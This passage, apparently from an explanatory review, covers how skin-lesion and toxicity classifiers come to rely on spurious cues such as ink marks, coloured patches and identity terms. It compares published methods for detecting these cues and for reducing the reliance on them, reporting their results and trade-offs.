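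They tested two other kinds of explanation. One, concept activation, measures how the output responds when the network's activations move towards a concept, such as stripes, that the user has defined with examples. It detected the tag and stripes if the user included them in the list of concepts. If the user left them out, the results for the other concepts did not distinguish a flawed network from a sound one. The other kind ranks the training pictures by their influence on a particular output. It could find other pictures with the tag, but only if the user started with a picture that had one.

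#### The experiment with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using these explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

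| Explanation shown | Sound network, not told | Flawed network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outputs only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the flawed network only if they knew about the possible cues and saw concept activation results. Uninformed participants never clearly rejected it, whichever explanation they saw.

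The explanations may still have helped a little. Uninformed people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept results rated the flawed network 3 and the sound one 4, while those who saw only outputs rated both 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the people who gave that rating had doubts at most. In a hospital, such doubts would matter only if they led someone to investigate.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to Adebayo and colleagues, and its subtitle claims that some explanations may work for unknown cues after all. It proposes one measure for all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used different comparisons for different types. A better measure could reveal useful information that the original comparisons missed, but a person might still overlook that information, so the measure would not overturn the result of the user study.

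Adebayo and colleagues did not test the grouping of saliency maps, so that method may still find unsuspected cues. An engineer who looks at a handful of pictures may never see a tag, but a program can group the maps of a whole collection. The ISIC archive has thousands of images with a coloured patch, which would give such a program plenty of examples. It would be less likely to find a cue like the blurred background, which the maps did not show.

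### Why a readable feature may not be in use

Developers often audit a network by listing possible cues and training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each cue from the network's internal activations. This is quick, but the result depends on which images they use.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images show melanomas, and that the edge of a microscope lens is visible in 90 of those 100 and in none of the other images. Even if a network recognised melanomas perfectly and did not react to the lens at all, a probe could predict "lens" for every melanoma and "no lens" for everything else, and be right about 990 of the 1,000 images. It would be detecting the diagnosis, which happens to correlate with the lens in these images.

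In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) present a method designed to avoid this mistake. It calculates, in four steps, how much of the variation in a layer of the network each cue explains after accounting for the diagnosis and the other cues.

1. Record the layer's activations for a few hundred images or more, along with labels for every listed cue and for the diagnosis.
2. Find the combination of activations and the combination of labels that vary together most strongly. Remove what they explain and repeat, so that each new pair is unrelated to the earlier ones.
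3. Divide the variation explained by each pair among the labels, starting with the label that has the largest weight. Each later label gets credit only for what it adds to those before it.
4. Report whatever is left as unexplained.

The shares for a layer always add up to one:

(shares of the listed cues) + (share of the diagnosis) + (unexplained share) = 1

In the example with the lens, the diagnosis would come first and explain the network's activity completely, leaving nothing for the lens.

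#### A planted microscope lens

Rane and colleagues tested their method, ICON, on the ISIC 2019 images. They first removed 795 images that already showed a microscope lens. They then trained ten networks to recognise skin conditions, adding an artificial lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 points. To measure how much each network relied on the lens, they compared its accuracy on test images with and without lenses. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points when 10% of the melanoma training images had the lens to 7.0 points when 90% did. These figures average over nine diagnostic classes, and only melanomas had the lens, so the effect on melanomas was probably much larger.

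ICON's score for the lens rose from about 0% in the clean network to 43% in the network whose training images contained it most often. Each score is a share of only what the 18 labels (nine for artefacts and nine for diagnoses) explained together, so 43% does not mean that the lens determined 43% of the diagnoses.

The researchers also audited the clean network, whose training images contained no lens, using test images in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma.

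| Audit of the clean network | Share given to the lens |
|---|---|
| ICON | Under 1% in every audit |
| Linear probe | Rose with the correlation, up to 12% |

An equal split among the 18 labels would have given each 5.6% of the probe's total. The highest share the probe gave to a lens that the network had never seen was about twice that.

ICON also found that both the clean network and one trained with lenses on 40% of melanomas represented the lens in their early layers, because it was visible in the test images. The lens disappeared from the later layers of the clean network but remained up to the final score in the other. A cue that remains this late is much more likely to affect the classification than one that appears only in the early layers.

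#### What ICON can miss

ICON avoids false alarms by crediting the strongest label, but this could also hide a real shortcut. If nearly every melanoma in the audit images has a lens, the lens and the diagnosis explain almost the same variation, and ICON may credit the diagnosis. When Rane and colleagues measured how ICON's score rose across the ten networks, only 10% of the melanomas in the audit images had a lens. Their test doesn't show whether ICON would still detect the shortcut in a collection where the cue and the diagnosis almost always agree, as they do for the ISIC patches. An auditor could reduce this risk by including images in which the cue and the diagnosis disagree.

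Rane and colleagues also assume that a network can't rely on an artefact that was absent from its training images. The network cannot have learned to associate that artefact with a label, but it may still react to it, as Pewton and colleagues' network did to large dark corners. Editing the image would reveal the reaction whether or not the network had learned the artefact as a shortcut.

The method has found at least one cue in real data. Rane and colleagues trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, and it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data where sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%. However, sex was one of 30 factors on their list, so the method selected it from known candidates.

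ICON cannot identify a cue that is missing from the list. It can only show that a large share of the variation in a network's output is unexplained, such as the roughly 22% it found for a network that estimated age from brain scans. The unexplained share could come from a missing cue, or from a listed cue that the network represents in a way the method's linear calculation can't capture.

### Starting from a hospital instead of a cue

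Developers may know which hospital supplied each picture but not what in the picture identifies the hospital. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, use this kind of information to search for the parts of the image involved.

One method compares saliency maps from three networks. The first network is the classifier under audit. The second was trained on the same task, but with data in which the suspected attribute, such as the hospital, was balanced across the labels. The third was trained to predict the attribute itself. If the maps for the audited classifier and the attribute network highlight the same areas, and the balanced network does not account for the overlap, those areas may contain a shortcut. The method then groups images with similar patterns, because one attribute can leave different traces in different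 images, and an average over the whole collection could hide these differences.

For their skin test, Achara and colleagues created a link between diagnosis and source in the training data. Of the 2,500 melanomas, 2,000 came from the BCN_20000 collection and 500 from HAM10000, and they reversed these numbers for moles. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of diagnosis and source was 25 or 38 percentage points, depending on the type of network. With roughly balanced training data, the gap was 11 or 14 points.

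The attribute networks identified the source of a skin image 99% of the time. This supports the suspicion that networks can recognise where ISIC images come from, though resizing may be part of the reason. Achara and colleagues resized all the images to the same square format. The BCN_20000 images were already square, but the HAM10000 images were wider than they were tall, so resizing could have made their lesions look squashed.

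The maps did not show one clear artefact. The suspected areas varied between groups of skin images, and some were close to the lesion or overlapped it. As expected, covering the areas that supposedly mattered for the diagnosis harmed the classifier more than covering random areas in every combination of dataset and network type except one. The exception was a standard convolutional network tested on skin images, so the method may not have separated useful evidence from the shortcut well, at least for that network.

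The groups were more useful for deciding which images to check. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to rank the other half by risk. In every dataset, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors. A dermatologist who can review only some images could start with these.

Even when several detectors are run together, someone must still choose which attribute to test for. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods for finding traces of known attributes, such as a patient's sex, in the internal numbers of medical-image networks. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods gave a false alarm every time. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 methods used in that test to agree removed the false alarms, but it would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which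 only five detected. Even if every method found traces of a patient's sex, that would not show that the network's diagnosis depends on it.

### Finding unsuspected cues in comments

Comments are easier to search than pictures because they are already divided into words. A tester can delete each word in turn from thousands of harmless comments, record how far the toxicity score falls, and rank the words by their average effect. This could reveal that "gay" raises the score even if nobody had suspected it. Using only harmless comments would keep most insults out of the top of the list, but a person would still have to decide which of the remaining words should not affect the score.

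Highlighting the most important words in a comment, the text equivalent of a saliency map, is less dependable. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in text classifiers and tested several highlighting methods. How well a method worked depended on the task, the type of shortcut and the dataset, so a developer could not rely on one method everywhere.

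A ranking of single words would also miss cues that don't depend on any particular word. Dixon and colleagues' networks were sensitive to the length of a comment, and a dialect may show in grammar as much as in vocabulary. The imagined scenes that Wang and colleagues collected can reveal broader cues, but only for topics the researchers chose in advance.

Another family of methods, slice discovery, looks for groups of similar examples on which a classifier makes many mistakes. Researchers can use it without naming a cue first. For a toxicity classifier, harmless comments about gay people could form such a group. Achara and colleagues point out that finding the group does not reveal which feature caused the errors, so someone would still have to read the comments, guess the cause and test that guess.

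Slice discovery also works only where the classifier makes mistakes. It would have missed the coloured patches, because Nauta and colleagues' network made almost no mistakes on the archive's images that contained them. It would also miss harmless comments in African American English that raters had labelled toxic, because flagging them as toxic counts as correct.

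## What reduces the reliance on wrong cues, and what does it cost?

Once developers know that a classifier relies on a cue, they can remove the cue from the inputs, add training examples that contradict it, penalise the network for using it, or give more weight to the cases the classifier gets wrong. Most of these methods reduce some errors and increase others, and a few have led a network to learn a new cue in place of the old one.

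### Removing everything but the lesion

The simplest remedy for ink beside a mole is to crop it out of the image. When the Heidelberg researchers did this by hand, almost all of the false alarms disappeared. Clinics are unlikely to crop every image by hand, so developers use segmentation, in which a second network outlines the lesion and a program blanks out the rest.

Erasing the background also discards any useful signs in the surrounding skin. When Bissoto and colleagues did this, their networks lost about 0.05 of AUC on ISIC images and slightly more on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, where the AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.771. The loss on the Atlas suggests that the background supplied more than shortcuts peculiar to the ISIC archive, since removing those should not have hurt performance on a different collection. Poor lesion outlines may explain part of the loss, because a network had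 drawn the outlines for the Atlas images.

Segmentation can't remove hair, gel bubbles or rulers that lie across the lesion. It may also add a new cue. If the segmentation network draws smoother edges around moles than around melanomas, the classifier can learn to use that difference.

### Repainting the surrounding skin

Another option is to vary the background so much during training that it no longer helps predict the diagnosis. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) did this in *CAMEO* by painting artificial skin around the lesions in HAM10000 images.

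1. Train a classifier on ordinary images and compute two kinds of saliency map for each training image.
2. Add faint noise to the image and check whether its map changes. If it changes a lot, make two repainted copies of the image instead of one, with a wider range of skin tones.
3. Blank out the top right corner of the maps, where a ruler often appears in this collection. Average the two maps, keep the strongest 40% of pixels and tidy them into one connected area, which stands for the lesion.
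4. Keep that area unchanged and paint the rest with textured skin in one of six tones, from very light to deep brown.
5. Train a new classifier on the original and repainted images together.

To test the result, the researchers placed 150 lesions on backgrounds of all six tones and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

| Measure | Ordinary training | CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed with the background | 19.8% | 5.4% |
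| Accuracy on 342 unaltered images | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| AUC on the same 342 images | 0.912 | 0.913 |
| Accuracy on 100 real images of dark skin | 64% | 66% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the training five times, changing the background lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 points for the ordinary classifier and 2.1 points for the CAMEO classifier.

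These tests favour CAMEO because the same painting process produced both the test and training backgrounds. The real images of dark skin are a better guide to how it would work in a clinic, and of those it classified only two more in every 100 correctly. On the 63 of these images that most resembled the training data, its AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.796 for ordinary training. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that CAMEO helps patients with dark skin.

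Realistic skin tones were unnecessary. A classifier trained with random backgrounds that did not imitate skin reached 81.6% accuracy on images with changed backgrounds, compared with 81.0% for CAMEO. The lesion outlines did not need to be accurate either. Those from the saliency maps matched dermatologists' outlines less well than a simple brightness threshold did.

The variety of backgrounds did matter. An early version of the method filled every background with one flat colour, and the resulting classifier was right on 78.7% of unaltered images but only 56.4% of those with changed backgrounds. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat colour had become a new shortcut. They also tried repainting only the melanoma images, to make up for the shortage of melanomas. That classifier did almost as well as CAMEO on its training images but was less accurate on new ones (79.5%, against 83.6% for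 CAMEO). They attribute the drop to overfitting to the artificial backgrounds. Nauta and colleagues ran a similar risk when they painted artificial skin over patches that appeared only in benign images.

### Training a network to lose seven artefacts

Bissoto and colleagues tried to remove artefacts from the network's internal representation instead of from the images. They had labelled dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches by hand. The network's early layers fed one part that made the diagnosis and seven small classifiers, one to detect each artefact.

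The network first learned to diagnose lesions in the usual way. In a second phase, the seven classifiers learned to detect the artefacts, while the optimiser changed the early layers to make this harder. Each change to the early layers was proportional to

−∇*L*(diagnosis) + 0.3 Σₖ ∇*L*ₖ

where *L*ₖ is the loss of the classifier for artefact *k*. The first term lowers the diagnostic loss and the second raises the artefact losses. If this succeeds, the early layers keep what they need for the diagnosis but no longer carry readable traces of ink or rulers.

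An ordinary test would make such a method look harmful, because a network that stops using a shortcut usually scores lower. Bissoto and colleagues therefore built "trap sets" by dividing the images so that artefacts were strongly associated with one diagnosis in training and with the opposite diagnosis in the test. A network that relies on artefacts can then get an AUC below 0.5, meaning it ranks benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not. The table gives the AUCs for ResNet-18, the only network they trained in all three ways.

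| Training | Trap test | Atlas images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Background erased | 0.624 | 0.705 |
| Artefacts unlearned | 0.514 | 0.760 |

Unlearning the artefacts improved the network's performance on both tests, but only to about chance level on the trap test. Erasing the background helped more on the trap test but slightly lowered performance on the Atlas. Bissoto and colleagues also tried a larger dataset and deeper artefact classifiers, but neither improved the results. They concluded that such methods were not ready to solve the problem in skin images.

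One difficulty is that artefacts are easy to detect. Networks that the researchers trained separately to recognise each artefact had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.98. Even when a black box covered 90% of the image, a network could detect patches with an AUC of 0.98.

Attia and Mukherjee had no more success with a similar method. They used it to make a network discard information about how bright the edge of the image was. The network then scored 73.4% on images with changed backgrounds, about the same as their ordinary classifiers.

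### A penalty for using coloured patches

Developers can also measure how much a patch contributes to the output and add that amount to the training loss. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, minimised the sum of two errors:

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ |β(patch) − 0|

The first term is the usual loss, which compares the output *f*(*x*) with the label *y*. In the second term, β(patch) is the patch's contribution to the output, and zero is the contribution it should make. λ sets how much the second term counts.

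The researchers calculated β using contextual decomposition, which splits the activity at each layer of the network into a part that comes from the chosen pixels and a part that comes from everything else. The method carries both parts forward to the last layer, where they add up to the network's raw output.

Someone still has to locate the patches. The researchers' program divided each image into areas of similar colour and marked those that differed strongly from the typical colour of white people's skin. On an image of dark skin, the program could mark the skin itself.

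They trained VGG16, the type of network that Nauta and colleagues later used, on ISIC images in which about half of the benign lesions had a patch. For comparison, they trained one network without the patch images and another with an older penalty based on gradients.

| Training | AUC on images without patches | AUC on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
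| Penalty on patches | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Older gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The new penalty improved performance slightly without visibly reducing accuracy. It scored 0.01 higher than simply leaving out the patch images. The older penalty did much worse, but the researchers had to train it with different settings because of memory limits.

These AUCs are weak evidence of how far the network stopped using patches. Images without patches cannot be used to test whether the network relies on them, and in the full test set a patch is still a reliable sign of a benign lesion. Pasting patches into malignant images, as Nauta and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

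Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods that correct a network through its explanations, including Rieger's. On handwritten digits with misleading squares added, ordinary training gave 78.9% accuracy on test images, and the six methods raised it to 96.6–99.1%. On ISIC 2019 images, ordinary training gave 88.4%, and none of the methods did better. The researchers had a version of the digits without the squares for comparison, but no such version of the skin images.

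They also scored how strongly each network's saliency maps still highlighted the misleading area. For Rieger's method on skin images, the score depended on the type of map.

| Type of saliency map | Ordinary training | Rieger's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2% | 5.4% |
| LIME | 63.6% | 67.4% |

Judging by Grad-CAM maps, the penalty almost eliminated the network's reliance on the patches, but LIME maps showed no effect. Another of the six methods, which penalised Grad-CAM maps directly, reduced the Grad-CAM score to 0.9%, but the LIME score was still 34.7%. A network can evidently learn to lower its score on one kind of map without reducing its reliance on the cue to the same extent.

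### A penalty for using identity terms

A coloured patch should never affect a diagnosis, but an identity term can be part of an attack, so a penalty that made the network ignore the term completely would cause it to miss some attacks. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) designed a penalty to reduce this problem.

They first measured how much a word raises the hate score whatever surrounds it. They hid the word, noted the change in score, and repeated this while a language model replaced the neighbouring words with other plausible ones. The word's importance is the average change:

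φ(*w*) = E[*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)]

Here *s*(*x*) is the difference between the network's raw scores for "hate" and "not hate". The full training loss is then

*L* = *L*′ + α Σ φ(*w*)²

where *L*′ is the usual loss and the sum runs over the identity terms in the post. If α is 0.1, a word with an importance of 2 adds 0.4 to the loss, while a word with an importance of 0.5 adds only 0.025. Training therefore pushes hardest against words that raise the score a lot in any context. The network may still use an identity term in combination with particular words around it.

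Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They chose 25 identity terms from the words a simpler classifier relied on most. To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 New York Times articles that contained these terms, assuming that none was hateful. They also tested the cruder remedy of deleting the terms from all posts and articles. The results are averages over ten training runs.

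| Training | Hateful Gab posts caught | Share of flagged Gab posts that were hateful | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 69.9% | 22.2% |
| Identity terms deleted | 60.1% | 67.6% | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 70.2% | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 64.3% | 9.9% |

Deleting identity terms more than halved the false alarms on news articles, but the classifier missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts in the Gab test. The strong penalty reduced these false alarms by the same amount without making the classifier miss more hateful posts.

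The strong penalty had a different drawback, which was more false alarms on harmless Gab posts. Judging by the averages, ordinary training wrongly flagged about 107 of the 1,214 harmless posts, and the strong penalty about 143. A website with similar posts would therefore get more false alarms overall, even though the classifier handled newspaper articles much better. The weak penalty avoided this increase but achieved less than half of the improvement on news.

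The penalty also changed which words raised the hate score most. Before it, "muslim", "jews" and "mosques" were among the top 20. Afterwards, the top 20 included "poisoned", "blamed" and "infection", which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the network had learned from the context of the identity terms. But "alive" and "stayed" also moved into the top 20, and "stayed" climbed more than 5,600 places. Neither word has an obvious link with hate, so the network may have replaced some of its old cues with new accidental ones.

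Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, retested this penalty on four datasets. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flagged comments that are toxic. With the penalty, F1 rose slightly on two datasets, stayed the same on one and fell from 0.768 to 0.755 on the largest dataset, which contains comments from Wikipedia.

Zhao and colleagues object to any method that makes a classifier give less weight to identity terms, because the terms are sometimes needed to recognise an attack. When a comment contains such a term, their alternative also gives the network a score for how subjective the comment is. They had noticed that the harmless comments BERT flagged as toxic tended to be more factual than the toxic ones it caught.

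On the Wikipedia comments, this reduced false alarms from 750 to 738 and increased missed toxic comments from 168 to 170. The gain is small partly because only 6% of these comments contained a term on the list. The subjectivity scores were also unreliable. For example, the scoring program rated a comment as highly subjective when its writer hoped an event would not cause hatred of Muslims, and the classifier still flagged it.

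### When extra examples backfire

Dixon and colleagues reduced the bias by adding harmless texts that contained identity terms. In a more laborious method, people change as few words as possible in existing posts to change the label, for example by turning a hateful post into a harmless one. In principle, a network trained on both versions should learn what determines the label.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, compared BERT classifiers trained with and without such edited posts. They tested the classifiers on the HateCheck test suite and on posts from other datasets that mention a group or a gender.

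| Test | Training data | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Hateful or sexist posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, posts naming a group | Original | 36% | 44% |
| | With edited posts | 43% | 24% |
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | Original | 16% | 64% |
| | With edited posts | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Original | 24% | 35% |
| | With edited posts | 8% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Original | 32% | 57% |
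| | With edited posts | 49% | 41% |

In three of the four tests, the edited posts helped the classifier catch more abuse but also made it flag more harmless posts. When detecting hate speech in posts that name a group, it wrongly flagged about 61 more of the 865 harmless posts and caught about 125 more of the 625 hateful ones. A website that cares mainly about missed abuse might accept this, but the method worsened the original problem of wrongly flagging people who write about their own identity.

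The kind of edit helps to explain this. An editor can make a sexist post harmless by replacing "women" with a word unrelated to gender. The training data then contain a sexist post with the word "women" and an almost identical harmless post without it, which teaches the network that the word itself is decisive. Sen and colleagues found the highest false positive rates on HateCheck in classifiers trained only on edits of this type, and lower rates in classifiers trained on a mix of types.

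The exception in the table fits this account. Most edits to hateful posts had changed words that expressed feeling rather than the group's name. The resulting classifier correctly passed sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the original had flagged.

Balancing the data can also increase false positives. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) built a training set from Civil Comments and generated text, with 50,000 examples in each of four groups: toxic or harmless, with or without a mention of identity. This meant that mentioning an identity no longer predicted toxicity in the training set, but a simple classifier's false positive rate rose from 3% to 10% on comments that mention an identity, and from 1% to 6% on the others.

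The likely reason is that half of the new training set was toxic, compared with about 8% of the original comments. The training set therefore had a much higher share of toxic comments than the test set, and the classifier gave higher scores to everything. A higher threshold could undo much of this increase. The rate for comments that mention an identity went from about three times the rate for other comments to less than twice, but the gap between the two rates doubled from two percentage points to four.

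### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and rare groups have little influence on an average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of *L*_*g*(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and *L*_*g* for the average loss in group *g*, such as harmless comments that mention gay people. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight and increases it while that group's loss is high. The larger weight gives that group more influence on the parameter updates until another group has the highest loss.

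Removing the reliance on a wrong cue can lower average accuracy, as in the invented ink example from the discussion of training. When ink matched the diagnosis in 90% of training images and the noise in the lesion feature was 1, the classifier with the highest average accuracy was right 93% of the time. But it was right on only 46% of the images where ink and diagnosis disagreed. Group DRO would give ink no weight, because any reliance on it lowers accuracy in one of the groups. Accuracy would then be 84% in every group, so the worst group would gain 38 points and the average would lose 9.

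The trade-off was better on Civil Comments. In the WILDS tests, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to about 70% and lowered average accuracy from 92% to about 90%. Balancing toxic and harmless comments, without using identity information, did almost as well. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting the shortage of toxic examples, and less from breaking the link between identity terms and toxicity.

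Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the rare examples, as Sagawa and colleagues found for other ways of weighting them. The method works by reducing the training loss of the worst group, so it has little left to improve once that loss is close to zero in every group. Developers therefore combine it with strong regularisation or stop the training early.

#### Retraining only the last layer

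In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method that takes much less computation. They train a network as usual, then retrain only the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a score, on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. On Civil Comments, this also brought worst-group accuracy to about 70%, with an average of about 87%.

If retraining only the last layer helps, the features needed for a better decision must already have been in the network, because the frozen layers cannot learn anything new. The original last layer must have given those features too little weight. Developers may therefore need only a few hundred balanced examples instead of a new training set.

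This could work for identity terms, because even the first version of Perspective almost always scored toxic template sentences about gay people higher than harmless ones, although it scored both too high.

It could also work for patches. Nauta and colleagues trained only the final layers of their skin classifier, on top of features learned from general photographs, so the link between patches and benign lesions must have arisen in those layers. The features were frozen, so learning the shortcut could not have removed information about lesions from them.

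The method should work less well when the whole network has learned from skewed data, since the deeper layers may have lost part of the intended feature. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks ignored complex features entirely when a simple one was available. An early version of CAMEO provides weak evidence for the same effect. It started from a network already trained on ordinary images and reached 78.7% accuracy on images with changed backgrounds, while the final version started without any skin training and reached 81.0%. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the starting point may not be the cause.

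### Missing groups and wrong labels

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need examples from every group, but the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues used contain no malignant lesion with a patch. Weighting cannot make up for a missing group, so developers would have to collect such images or paste patches into pictures of melanomas.

Someone also has to label the groups. Bissoto and colleagues labelled their seven artefacts by hand, and raters labelled part of Civil Comments. Each new cue requires another round of labelling, and cues that nobody suspects go unlabelled.

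Some methods try to reduce the reliance on wrong cues without using group labels. They assume that a network learns shortcuts early, so the examples a weak classifier gets right most easily are those that fit the shortcut. Developers can remove those examples or give them less weight. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tested methods of this kind on toxic language in 2021 and found that they gave limited protection, and less against bias related to African American English than against bias related to particular words.

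Wrong labels make dialect a harder case. If raters have marked harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, a method that puts more emphasis on that group will make the classifier reproduce the raters' mistakes more closely. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the labels by using a language model to rewrite the tweets in Standard American English, then giving each original tweet the label that a classifier assigned to its rewritten version. This reduced the association between the dialect and toxicity, but it depends on the language model preserving the tone of tweets in a dialect that human raters had misread.
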